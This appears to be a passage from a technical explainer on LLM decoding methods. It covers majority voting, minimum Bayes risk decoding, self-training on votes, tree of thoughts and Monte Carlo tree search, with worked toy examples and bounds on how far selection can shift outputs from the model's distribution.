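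### The distribution that a vote produces

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them with probability $q$. That answer wins a vote of $2m+1$ samples if it appears at least $m+1$ times, which has the probability

$$P_m(q)=\sum_{j=m+1}^{2m+1}\binom{2m+1}{j}q^j(1-q)^{2m+1-j}$$

If a coin toss settles ties, an even number of votes, such as four, gives the same probabilities as one vote fewer. The table shows how often an answer wins, given how often the model produces it in a single sample.

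| Votes | Answer A in the toy model | An answer at 55% | An answer at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 1% |
| 5 | 68% | 59% | 0.001% |
| 41 | 90% | 74% | below $10^{-30}$ |
| 101 | 98% | 84% | negligible |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | negligible |

The last column supports the argument from imitation, because majority voting protects against rare answers in a way that beam search does not. To win a vote of five, a rare answer has to appear in at least three independent samples, so its chance of winning is roughly proportional to the cube of its probability in a single sample.

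The middle column is more worrying, because voting can also amplify a common mistake. Suppose that 55% of the people who write about a question repeat a dangerous misconception, and that the model has learned this proportion. Someone who samples one answer gets the misconception 55% of the time, and may notice the disagreement by sampling again. A majority vote over 1,001 samples returns the misconception almost every time. The density ratio stays small, since an answer with a probability of 55% can become at most 1.8 times as likely, but the user almost never sees the caution that 45% of the samples contained.

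Majority voting also compares only the final answers, so it doesn't filter out problems elsewhere in the text. If the decoder shows the user a random output from those that reached the winning answer, its text is an ordinary sample from the model given that answer. Suppose one output in a thousand contains an insult, whichever answer it reaches. The user will then see an insult one time in a thousand, however many outputs the decoder samples.

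*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) relates the number of votes needed for the leading answer to win reliably to Δ, the gap in probability between the correct answer and the next most likely one. After $n$ samples, the correct answer leads by about $n\Delta$ votes, while chance moves the lead up or down by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. The lead exceeds this noise once $n$ is well above $1/\Delta^2$. In the toy model, the gap is 0.2 and A wins 95% of the time with about 65 votes. With a gap of 0.02, reaching 95% would take about 6,800 votes.

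By the same analysis, best-of-n needs only about $1/\Delta$ samples, because one correct sample is enough. This assumes a score that is higher for the correct answer than for any other, whereas majority voting needs no score. Both results also assume that the correct answer is the model's most likely one.

The same arithmetic applies to errors. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 51% of the time, a majority vote over 41 samples returns it only about 55% of the time. A vote of practical size therefore doesn't make an error nearly certain unless it already has a clear lead.

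### When more votes lower accuracy

On a question with two possible answers, adding votes steadily raises accuracy if the model gives the correct answer more than half the time, and steadily lowers it if less than half the time. A test set mixes both kinds of question, so its average accuracy can change direction as votes are added. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, where GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions in high-school physics first rose with the number of votes and then fell. Voting helped on the questions where the model's most likely answer was correct and hurt on the others.

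The turn comes from a difference in speed. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, builds a full analysis of two-answer voting on the change that two extra votes make:

$$P_{m+1}(q)-P_m(q)=\binom{2m+1}{m+1}\bigl(q(1-q)\bigr)^{m+1}(2q-1)$$

Two extra votes can change the result only if it was within one vote, which explains the binomial coefficient and the power. The sign of $2q-1$ determines whether the change is positive or negative. The term $q(1-q)$ is largest near $q=0.5$, so extra votes keep affecting close questions long after the results on lopsided ones have settled.

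Suppose 60% of the questions on a test are easy, and the model samples the correct answer to them 90% of the time. The other 40% are hard, and it samples the correct answer to those 40% of the time. A single sample gets 70.0% of the test right. Three votes get 72.4%, because accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly. After that, it has little room left to rise, while accuracy on the hard questions keeps falling. Overall accuracy is 72.2% with five votes, 69.8% with eleven and 61% with 101, and it approaches 60%, the share of easy questions.

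Chen and colleagues give a formula for the best number of votes in a mixture like this. Write α for the share of easy questions, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the probability of a correct sample on an easy and a hard one:

$$K^*=2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

It marks the point where the gains on easy questions cancel the losses on hard ones. For the example it gives 3.65, in agreement with the peak at three votes. (Their theorem on when the curve rises before it falls has the inequality for α the wrong way round. The rise requires enough easy questions, as both this formula and Liu's equation imply.)

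A developer can't tell from single-sample accuracy how accuracy will change with more votes. Liu constructs five sets of questions on which one sample is right 75% of the time. As the votes increase, accuracy stays flat on one set, falls quickly on another and rises slowly on a third. On the fourth it rises and then falls, and on the fifth it dips before climbing past its starting point. Accuracy stays flat if a model always gets three quarters of the questions right and always gets the rest wrong, because repeating a question doesn't change whether the model gets it right.

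Small trials don't settle the matter either. Liu proves that a developer with $J$ samples per question can determine the accuracy of votes only up to size $J$, even with an unlimited supply of questions. Two populations of questions can look identical with five samples per question and still differ in accuracy on larger votes. Chen and colleagues did predict the best number of votes from a small number of samples, but they assumed a particular shape for each question's curve. Their predictions were accurate on the GPT-3.5 tasks they tried but may not hold for other models or questions.

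With more than two possible answers, a wrong answer can win the vote without a majority. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves a worst-case bound on the regret of voting, which is the expected gap in quality between the best possible answer and the one the decoder returns. In the case it constructs, several wrong answers are each more probable than the correct one, and the regret stays above a fixed constant however many samples the decoder draws. For example, if the correct answer has a probability of 10% and three wrong answers have 30% each, a single sample is correct 10% of the time, but a vote over many samples is almost never correct.

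The proof extends to votes weighted by a score, even a perfectly accurate one. If a wrong answer deserves half the score of the right one but appears more than twice as often, it wins the weighted vote.

In Di and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, majority voting's accuracy stayed low on competition problems from AIME, an American mathematics exam, as the number of samples rose from 100 to 2,000. On the easier MATH-500 problems, voting got 86.4% right, against 83.6% for best-of-n with a learned reward model. A combination of the two got up to 87.4% right. It first discarded every answer below a minimum share of the samples, then let the reward model choose among the rest. This filter removes rare answers however highly the reward model scores them, so it keeps some of the protection that voting offers.

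Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, found that rewording prompts or adding ideas to them improves best-of-n, but they identify majority voting as a case where this brings no gain. This makes sense, because best-of-n can benefit from a single correct sample from any prompt, while majority voting needs the correct answer to be the most common one across all the prompts.

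### Free text and minimum Bayes risk decoding

Voting requires a way to tell whether two outputs give the same answer. This is trivial for numbers, but essays or translations may never match exactly, as happened with most sentences in Eikema and Aziz's Nepali and Sinhala tests. If no outputs match, every candidate has one vote, and if the decoder breaks the tie at random, the user receives an ordinary independent sample.

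Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, call voting "not applicable" to tasks such as coding, where there is no efficient way to check whether two answers are equivalent, and use best-of-n instead. For olympiad problems in mathematics and physics, where the reasoning must also be correct, they vote on the final answer and then ask the language model to pick the best solution among those that reached it, so the text a user receives has been selected twice.

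Grouping only some equivalent replies can be worse than grouping none. The made-up model has 10,000 harmless replies and one stock threat at 1%. If we draw 1,000 samples and return the most common exact text, we get the threat more than 99% of the time, because it appears about ten times and the most common harmless reply usually appears no more than three times. (Choosing among $n$ samples can't make an output more than $n$ times as likely, but with 1,000 samples that limit still allows this increase.) A vote suppresses a rare answer only when some other answer is more common, as the harmless replies would have been if all 10,000 were grouped as one answer.

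Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. The decoder draws samples $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and returns the candidate $c$ that is most similar to them on average, according to a similarity metric $u$:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{c}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}u(c,y_j)$$

The candidates are usually the samples themselves. If $u$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the method is majority voting. The name "minimum Bayes risk" comes from decision theory, where the Bayes risk of a choice is its expected loss. Here the loss is dissimilarity, and the model's own samples stand in for the unknown correct output.

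For the threat example, let $u$ be the share of token positions at which two replies agree. With ten equally likely tokens at each position, two harmless replies agree at 10% of positions on average, and a harmless reply scores about 0.099 against the whole set of samples. The threat shares no tokens with the harmless replies, so it matches only other copies of itself and scores about 0.01. Minimum Bayes risk decoding therefore practically never returns it. Exact voting on the same 1,000 samples returned the threat almost every time.

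The decoder favors any answer that the metric overrates as similar to the others, so a modest error in the metric can determine every output. For example, a model might answer a yes-or-no question with "yes" in 45% of samples, "no" in 45%, and a vague non-answer in the other 10%. Suppose the metric rates identical answers at 1, "yes" against "no" at 0, and the vague reply against either at 0.6. Then "yes" and "no" each score 0.51 on average and the vague reply scores 0.64, so the decoder always returns the vague reply, ten times as often as the model gives it. If the metric had rated the vague reply's similarity to "yes" and "no" at 0.4 instead, the vague reply would have lost.

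Translation researchers call this problem metric bias and have studied it in papers such as *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024). It also makes evaluation unreliable, because a developer who scores translations with the same metric the decoder used to select them will see high scores whether or not the translations are better. Majority voting on short answers largely avoids the problem, because a check that two numbers are equal leaves little to exploit. The more open-ended the task, the more the method depends on a learned or approximate measure of agreement, and the less it differs from selecting for an outside score.

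### Training a model on its own votes

Voting at decoding time doesn't change the model, so its output probabilities for later questions stay the same. Developers can also use the winning answer as a training target. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists consensus among a model's own outputs as one source of training signals that need no human labels.

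*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of this called test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the model samples a small group of answers, often eight. Training rewards the samples that match the most common answer, which raises that answer's probability, and the process repeats with the updated model. Each question ends up locked into a single answer, with "locked" defined as an answer reaching a probability of 95%. In the sets trained for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked, and no other answer ever overtook the locked one.

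The answer that leads at the start does not always win. In the toy model, a majority vote over eight samples rewards A 71% of the time and B 29%. If B wins the first few votes, its probability rises, which makes it more likely to win the next one, and its early lead can become permanent. In one simulated question with two close leaders, repeated small votes with training in between settled on the runner-up in 30% of runs, whereas a single large vote at decoding time would have picked the original leader almost every time.

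An answer's chance of winning also depends on how the network stores the alternatives. The same weights determine the probabilities of all answers, so lowering the probability of a third answer can also lower that of one of the leaders. Training on one question can also change the answer probabilities for another. When 64 questions shared their trainable weights, the initial leader won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when each question was trained separately. Hwang and colleagues measured these interactions before training and used them to forecast which answer would win. Their forecasts outperformed a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

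Locking in the leading answer can help or hurt accuracy. Hwang and colleagues trained on 500 multiple-choice questions per model, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B the answer that led at the start was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of them. A lucky early run would correct the model's answer to one of these questions, but an unlucky one would spoil an answer that the model had been getting right. They cite Lin and colleagues (2026), who found that a wrong majority was nearly irreversible once established.

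This kind of training weakens the argument from imitation more than voting does, because it builds the result of the selection into the weights. After lock-in, all the other answers to a question share less than 5% of the probability, even if one of them began at 40%, so independent sampling no longer recovers what people would have said. Rare answers still seldom benefit. In the simplest version of Hwang and colleagues' theory, with two close leaders and very small training steps, an answer that starts behind both has almost no chance of winning. In real networks, a third answer sometimes won, mainly where three or more had started close together.

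The experiments used models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and single-letter answers, so they don't show how lock-in works when a model reasons at length or writes free text.

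## What do tree of thoughts and Monte Carlo tree search select for?

Tree of thoughts and Monte Carlo tree search select outputs that a judge scores highly. The judge may be the model itself, a second network or a program that checks answers. Unlike best-of-n, these methods also score unfinished outputs, so the decoder can drop a poor start early and extend a better one. The model's probabilities affect which continuations the decoder considers and how soon it tries them. The more the decoder searches, the more the judge's scores determine what the user receives.

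### How a reasoning trace becomes a tree

A model using chain of thought writes one path from the prompt to an answer. If the decoder generates several versions of the next step and keeps more than one, the path branches into a tree. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026), the prompt is the root, each node is a partial output, and each edge adds a step. Complete outputs are the leaves. Beam search also explores such a tree, with one token per edge and log-probability as the score.

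A step in the search tree can be a token, a sentence or a whole paragraph. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. If each step is a token, the decoder can list the possible next tokens, but the tree is as deep as the output is long. Using sentences makes the tree shallow, but there are far too many possible sentences to list, so the decoder samples a few at each node and the search never evaluates the others.

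A rare step therefore has a fair chance of selection only if the search draws enough samples. A sentence that the model writes 2% of the time has an 11% chance of appearing in 6 samples, a 33% chance in 20 and a 64% chance in 50. Feng and colleagues varied the number of samples on the Game of 24, a number puzzle. One of their searches solved 41.6% of the puzzles with up to 6 candidates per node, 63.3% with up to 20 and 74.5% with up to 50.

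The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that build a different kind of tree, in which every node is a complete solution and every edge is a revision.

### Tree of thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, built a search in which a single language model both proposes the steps and judges them, through prompts alone. Whoever sets it up has to make four choices:

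1. What counts as a step, or "thought". It should be small enough for the model to produce several good versions, and large enough for the model to judge.
2. How to get candidates. The decoder can sample them independently, or ask for a list in one go, which avoids duplicates.
3. How to judge them. The model can rate each partial solution by itself, or look at several and vote for the most promising.
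4. How to move through the tree. Breadth-first search keeps the $b$ best nodes at each level, like a beam. Depth-first search follows the best candidate until it reaches an answer or the judge calls the position hopeless, then backtracks to the parent node and tries the next candidate.

The best-known experiment used the Game of 24, in which the player gets four numbers and has to reach 24 with basic arithmetic, using each number once. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. A conventional program can solve any such puzzle by trying every sequence of three operations, of which there are fewer than 4,000. The experiment tested whether a language model could manage the search by its own judgement.

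In May 2023, Yao and colleagues ran tree of thoughts on 100 fairly hard puzzles in which the goal was to reach 24 from a set of numbers. Each equation was one thought. At every node, GPT-4 proposed next equations and rated each one three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" for whether the numbers left over could still reach 24. The decoder kept the best five candidates.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
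|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, up to 10 corrections after being told it was wrong | 27% |
| Direct answer, any of 100 attempts correct | 33% |
| Chain of thought, any of 100 attempts correct | 49% |
| Tree of thoughts, keeping 1 candidate | 45% |
| Tree of thoughts, keeping 5 candidates | 74% |

The "any of 100" rows favor sampling, because picking out the correct attempt requires an exact checker, which tree of thoughts did not use. Tree of thoughts still scored higher, and it generated less text, about 5,500 tokens per puzzle against 6,700 for the 100 chains, although it cost more in dollars.

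The 100 chains solved 49% of the puzzles, so GPT-4 failed all 100 attempts on about half of them. If every puzzle had the same 4% chance per chain, 100 chains would have solved 98%. Tree of thoughts solved at least 25 of the puzzles that all 100 chains failed. Around 60% of chains had already gone wrong at the first equation, and the tree search could discard such openings before building on them.

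So the search turned outputs that were rare under chain-of-thought sampling into the usual result. That was welcome here because the rare outputs were correct solutions, but the procedure would do the same for any rare output that the judge rated highly. (Part of the change came from the prompts. A request for a list of possible next steps draws on a different distribution from a request for a worked solution, before any selection takes place.)

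Proposing mattered more than judging in this game. The search solved 64% of puzzles when GPT-4 proposed and the weaker GPT-3.5 judged, and 31% when the roles were reversed.

Yao and colleagues tested backtracking on 20 small crosswords, which the decoder filled in one word at a time, depth first. When GPT-4 judged that some remaining clue could no longer be filled, the decoder gave up on that branch. This got 60% of the words right, compared with less than 16% for sampling and 20% for a version that couldn't backtrack. GPT-4 also wrongly judged some correct grids impossible because they contained rare words such as "agend", which it took for a typing error.

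### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search comes from programs that play board games, including AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It returns to promising nodes many times and keeps statistics on them. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, applied it to text one token at a time. Before committing to a token, their decoder runs a number of simulations, each with four stages:

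1. Selection: starting from the text so far, the decoder walks down the tree until it reaches a node it hasn't explored yet.
2. Expansion: it asks the language model for the next-token probabilities at that node, and adds the $k$ likeliest tokens as branches.
3. Evaluation: a value model estimates how good the finished output will be if the language model continues from there. If the output is already complete, the decoder uses its actual reward.
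4. Backup: the decoder adds one visit to every node on the path and updates their average values with the new result.

During selection, the decoder takes the branch with the highest total of two terms:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\left[Q(s,a)+c\,p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\right]$$

Here $s$ is the text at the current node and $a$ is a possible next token. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far after choosing $a$ at $s$. $p(a\mid s)$ is the language model's probability for the token, used as a prior, or initial guess, about which branches are worth exploring. $N(s)$ counts visits to the node, $N(s,a)$ counts visits to the branch, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The second term is an exploration bonus that is large for branches to which the model assigns high probability and shrinks as the decoder visits them.

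After the last simulation, the decoder samples the next token with probability proportional to $N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the branch's visit count. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most visited branch approaches 1. The decoder then adds the token to the text and repeats the search.

In the toy model, for example, the openings of A and B have priors of 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the value model rates the prompt at 0.5, everything under A at 0.4 and the opening of B at 0.7, and B's complete wording earns a reward of 0.9. We set $c=1$, count one visit to the prompt at the start, and give each untried branch the prompt's value of 0.5, as Liu and colleagues do.

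| Simulation | Total for A | Total for B | Branch taken | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.60 = 1.10 | 0.5 + 0.40 = 0.90 | A | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 + 0.42 = 0.82 | 0.5 + 0.57 = 1.07 | B | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 + 0.52 = 0.92 | 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05 | B, then its full wording | 0.9 |

The first simulation goes to A only because the model assigns A a higher probability. The resulting value is low, so the second simulation goes to B. The third goes through B to the complete output, which has a value of 0.9, and backup raises B's average from 0.7 to 0.8.

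Under the same rule, A has 3 visits and B has 7 after ten simulations. After a hundred, A has 11 and B has 89, and after a thousand, A's share is about 4%. A decoder that takes the most visited branch after a hundred simulations always returns B, although A is the likelier answer under independent sampling. Beam search of width 2 also returns B, but tree search would have returned A if the value model had scored A higher.

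### How long the model's own probabilities matter

In the selection formula, the prior affects only the exploration bonus, and each visit to a branch shrinks that branch's bonus. The prior therefore determines which branches the search visits first, but given enough simulations, the average values determine where most of the visits go.

The decoder can take many simulations to try a rare token for the first time. Suppose a token has a prior of 0.001, a favourite has nearly all the rest, and $c=1$ again. If the favourite turns out exactly as good as expected, the decoder first tries the rare token after about 1,000 simulations. If the favourite turns out better than expected by 0.1, it takes about 12,000. Liu and colleagues ran 50 simulations per token, so a token this rare would usually go untried, but only because the number of simulations was limited. Unlike a quantilizer, the formula doesn't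 cap how much the search can favour a rare token. Once the decoder has tried one and the value model has scored it highly, the decoder visits it more often.

Developers can also weaken the prior deliberately. Liu and colleagues applied a temperature of 2 to it, which raises a token's prior from 1% to about 9% when the only alternative has 99%. In sentence-level search, the prior reflects the model's original probabilities even less. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) rescales the probabilities of the sampled sentences to add up to 1 at each node. If the only two candidates each had a one-in-a-million probability, each would get a prior of one half.

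Ugadiarov and colleagues also use a selection rule in which the declining influence of the prior is explicit. Apart from random noise at the root and a correction that spreads visits around, each candidate's score is

$$\log p(a\mid s)+(50+N_{\max})\,v$$

where $v$ is its estimated value and $N_{\max}$ is the number of visits to the most visited candidate. After 50 visits, a lead of 0.1 in value adds 10 to the score. That is enough to make up for a prior 22,000 times smaller.

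### Where the score comes from

The search procedure works the same way whatever score it gets. Liu and colleagues used it to continue negative prompts in a positive tone and positive prompts in a negative tone, with a separately tuned model and value model for each direction. The output had the desired tone 87% of the time in one direction and 91% in the other. What such a decoder optimizes therefore depends on where its scores come from, and there are broadly three possible sources.

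Tree of thoughts uses the language model's own judgement to evaluate candidates, which needs no extra training and works for tasks where nobody can write down a test. For a creative-writing task, GPT-4 drafted five plans, voted for the best, then wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. In a blind comparison with ordinary chain-of-thought passages, some of the paper's authors judged the tree-of-thoughts passage more coherent in 41 of 100 pairs and less coherent in 21. This search selects for what the model rates as promising when prompted, which can differ both from what the model usually writes and from what is correct.

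A learned value model is a second network that predicts the average final reward if the language model finishes a partial output by sampling. In the toy model, if a checker accepts two of A's six wordings, the opening of A has a value of one third. To train such a network, Feng and colleagues had a language model answer training questions, marked the answers, and adjusted the network to bring its prediction at each intermediate step as close as possible to the answer's mark. Ugadiarov and colleagues did much the same with 51 different answers per question.

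Liu and colleagues guided their search with a value model that needed no extra training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method for chat models, trains this model alongside the language model, and developers usually throw it away afterwards. They also tried guiding the search with the reward model, but it had learned to score only complete replies and was apparently a poor guide to incomplete ones. On a chatbot task, the average reward was 1.75 with the value model, 1.72 with no search and 1.70 with the reward model.

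A process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, can play the same role. Any learned score makes the decoder optimize a prediction based on past outputs, so the search also selects for outputs whose scores are too high.

An exact checker applies a fixed rule. A proof verifier accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of the logic, and a unit test runs a program and compares the result with the expected one. *Everything of Thoughts* (2023) used such a rule for the Game of 24, with a reward of 1 for a valid equation that equals 24 and −1 for anything else. A fixed rule makes no errors of judgement for the search to exploit, but the search optimizes only what the rule covers. A program that passes every test may still fail on other inputs, and a proof verifier doesn't check the text around the proof.

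Most checkers also need a complete output. To score a partial output, the decoder can have the model finish it and check the result, as in the original form of Monte Carlo tree search. Developers can instead train a value model on the checker's results, as *Everything of Thoughts* did with 1,225 puzzles.

The type of score affects how the decoder should combine results during backup. Suppose four continuations of one opening score 1, 0, 0 and 0, while four of another score 0.5 each. Taking the average favours the second opening, while taking the maximum favours the first. The maximum makes sense with a proof verifier, since one valid proof is enough, but if the score is noisy, the lone 1 may be a mistake. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend maxima for code that tests can check, and averages for mathematics with learned scores.

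Feng and colleagues compared different judges while keeping the generator (a version of Llama 2 7B tuned on each task) and the breadth-first search fixed.

| Judge | GSM8K | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No search (greedy decoding) | 41.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, asked by prompt | 37.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5, asked by prompt | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| Learned value model based on Llama 2 7B | 52.5% | 64.8% |

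Search gave worse results than no search when the small model scored its own outputs. The learned value model was a better scorer than GPT-3.5, a much stronger model in general, presumably because the value model was trained on how this generator's attempts at these tasks tended to end. All of these scoring models date from 2023, and current models may score their own outputs more accurately.

### What tree search gains at equal compute

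A tree search generates many steps that the user never sees, so comparing it with a single sample overstates its advantage. A fair comparison is with plain sampling that uses the same number of tokens and then selects among the complete outputs.

Judging each step can greatly reduce the number of steps a model has to generate. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. A whole chain is right once in a thousand attempts, so one success takes about 3,000 steps of text. With a perfect judge of single steps, the decoder needs about ten attempts per step, or 30 in all. It also returns an output that had a one-in-a-thousand chance under sampling. The advantage disappears if the judge can't tell good steps from bad.

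Feng and colleagues made this comparison for a search modelled on AlphaZero. For the sampling baseline, they drew complete outputs and chose among them with a learned reward model, by a weighted vote or, in chess, by taking the highest-scoring output.

| Task | Sampling and selection | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52.3% (500 tokens) | 51.9% (561 tokens) |
| Game of 24 | 50.6% (684 tokens) | 63.3% (412 tokens) |
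| Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) | 83.2% (273 tokens) | 99.4% (190 tokens) |
| Chess endgames won | 73.8% (782 tokens) | 96.9% (797 tokens) |

The search did not improve results on grade-school maths. It clearly improved them on the other three tasks, where one wrong step can ruin all the steps after it and a judge may well spot the mistake early.

The sentiment result from Liu and colleagues is weak evidence against best-of-n with a good judge. Tree search reached a positive tone in 87% of cases, compared with 51% for best-of-50, which did no better than a single sample. But single samples succeeded about half of the time, so 50 of them should usually have included a success. Either the successes were concentrated on certain prompts, or the value model was bad at picking complete outputs. Tree search could also use the actual reward whenever it reached a complete output, while best-of-50 relied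 on the value model.

Newer results on mathematics mostly agree with the GSM8K row. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that searches guided by a process reward model did no better than best-of-n, although they generated considerably more tokens. The reward model's scores became less reliable deeper into a solution. The version of Monte Carlo tree search that used only the scores of complete solutions had the best average rank among the tree methods.

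In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), a small Microsoft model solved 66.4% of MATH-500 using step-by-step search with a budget of 64, and 65.8% using best-of-64. A table in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a reward model that is at least 90% accurate as a requirement for Monte Carlo tree search.

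More search can even make answers worse. Ugadiarov and colleagues ran an AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K with increasing token budgets, again using Llama 2 7B. Accuracy was 56.0% with up to 2,000 tokens per problem and 56.7% with 6,000 to 8,000, then fell to 53.6% with 16,000 to 18,000. Best-of-32 got 53.4% with 3,500 tokens. They examined the failures and found that the search had concentrated its visits on a few branches and neglected better ones.

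The remedy was to divide the simulations evenly among the candidates at the root, drop the worse half, and repeat until one remained. This raised accuracy at the largest budget to 58.4%. On the Game of 24, both versions scored far higher than best-of-32, at 82.9% and 85.3% against 54.1%.

A small token budget can also end a search before it reaches an answer. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) limited a search based on Monte Carlo methods to 3,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the search reached a complete answer on only 26% of the problems because it had used its tokens on exploring. With 10,000 tokens, it reached one on 69%. A second method, which merged branches with similar meanings, found answers faster, but it often ran out of branches and then couldn't use a larger budget.

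According to *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026), most continuations sampled from the same node are near-duplicates in meaning, including in tasks other than mathematics. A tree with six branches per node may therefore give the judge only one or two distinct options, which reduces both the benefit of searching and how far the search can shift the output.

Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search helps mainly where something can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and programming. They estimate typical gains of 10 to 40% over greedy decoding on such tasks, though greedy decoding is easier to beat than sampling with equal compute. They expect little gain in open-ended writing. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how much tree search would help the strongest models of 2026.

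Many current models also do something that resembles tree search without help from the decoder. They try an approach in their written reasoning, reject it and start another. Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models*, call these models implicit because the reasoning structure lies in the weights, and contrast them with explicit systems that run a search outside the model. A decoder that samples and returns a single trace from an implicit model makes no selection, however many approaches the trace contains.

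Training can make explicit search implicit by building the effect of its selection into the model's weights, as training on majority votes does. Feng and colleagues trained their model on the successful outputs of its own tree search, and its greedy accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.4% to 47.9%.

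## How far can each strategy move outputs from the imitated distribution?

A decoder that returns one of $n$ independent samples can make an output at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the model. A tree search selects at every step, so its limits multiply. A limit of 16 times per step becomes about a trillion times over ten steps. Beam search and greedy decoding have no such limit, because they can return the same output every time, however improbable it was under the model.

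### Choosing among complete outputs

Suppose a decoder draws $n$ complete outputs independently and returns one of them. It can return $x$ only if $x$ is among the samples. Each sample has probability $p(x)$ of being $x$, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances (the union bound). So

$$d(x)\le 1-(1-p(x))^n\le n\,p(x)$$

and the density ratio is at most $n$. This argument doesn't depend on the selection rule, so it covers best-of-n, majority voting, and minimum Bayes risk decoding when the candidates are the samples. It would hold even if someone had designed the score to pick the worst output available. It also holds for events: with 16 samples, a one-in-a-million event becomes at worst a one-in-62,500 event.

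Best-of-n nearly reaches this limit for the highest-scoring outputs. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive the exact probability of each output under best-of-n. If no single output is very probable, the density ratio for an output that outscores a share $v$ of the model's samples is close to $nv^{n-1}$. With $n=16$, the ratio is 16 at the top, 1 at about the 83rd percentile, and 0.0005 at the median. Best-of-16 therefore makes the top-scoring 17% of the distribution more common and everything else rarer, so a rare harmful output becomes more likely only if it scores in that top 17%.

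The KL divergence is then

$$\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log\bigl(nv^{n-1}\bigr)\,dv=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=16$ the formula gives 1.84 nats, compared with the 2.77 nats that the ratio cap alone would allow. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n, although many papers have used it as the exact value. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. When $n$ is large, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time, so the divergence approaches $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing. In the toy model, best-of-16 with a score that prefers B has a divergence of 0.91 nats, about half of what the formula gives.

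The formula is accurate when the model has many possible outputs and none is very likely. The error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely output, or 480 times that probability when $n=16$. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. Beirami and colleagues tested four prompts on Gemma 9B, an open language model, and found that the formula was already loose at about 20 samples for prompts whose replies vary little, such as "What is the capital of France?" *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact if scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score.

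The formula also bounds the KL divergence of voting, although both proofs concern selection by a score. Any rule that picks from $n$ samples can raise an event's probability from ε to at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For every ε, best-of-n with a continuous score reaches this maximum on the set of top-scoring outputs whose original probability is ε, so it concentrates probability as much as any such rule can. By a standard inequality for convex functions, no other such rule has a larger KL divergence.

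### Choosing at every step

Now let the decoder build a tree $k$ steps deep, drawing at most $b$ children for each node from the model. Imagine that it draws the whole tree in advance and that the search only uncovers parts of it. Every path from the root to a leaf is an ordinary sample from the model, and there are at most $b^k$ paths. The paths share openings, so they aren't independent, but the union bound doesn't require independence. The probability that any path spells out $x$ is at most $b^k p(x)$, so

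$$\frac{d(x)}{p(x)}\le b^k$$

This limit holds regardless of the order in which the search explores the tree or how it scores the nodes. A search that finishes only a few paths can still approach the limit, because it uses scores to decide which paths to finish. In the tree of thoughts creative-writing experiment, for example, GPT-4 chose one of five plans and then one of five passages, which took ten drafts in total. The density ratio relative to drafting one plan and one passage is at most 25. Choosing among ten finished pieces would have limited the ratio to 10.

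The limit $b^k$ applies only when the decoder samples the children independently, so it doesn't cover tree of thoughts in the Game of 24, where the model proposed a list of next steps.

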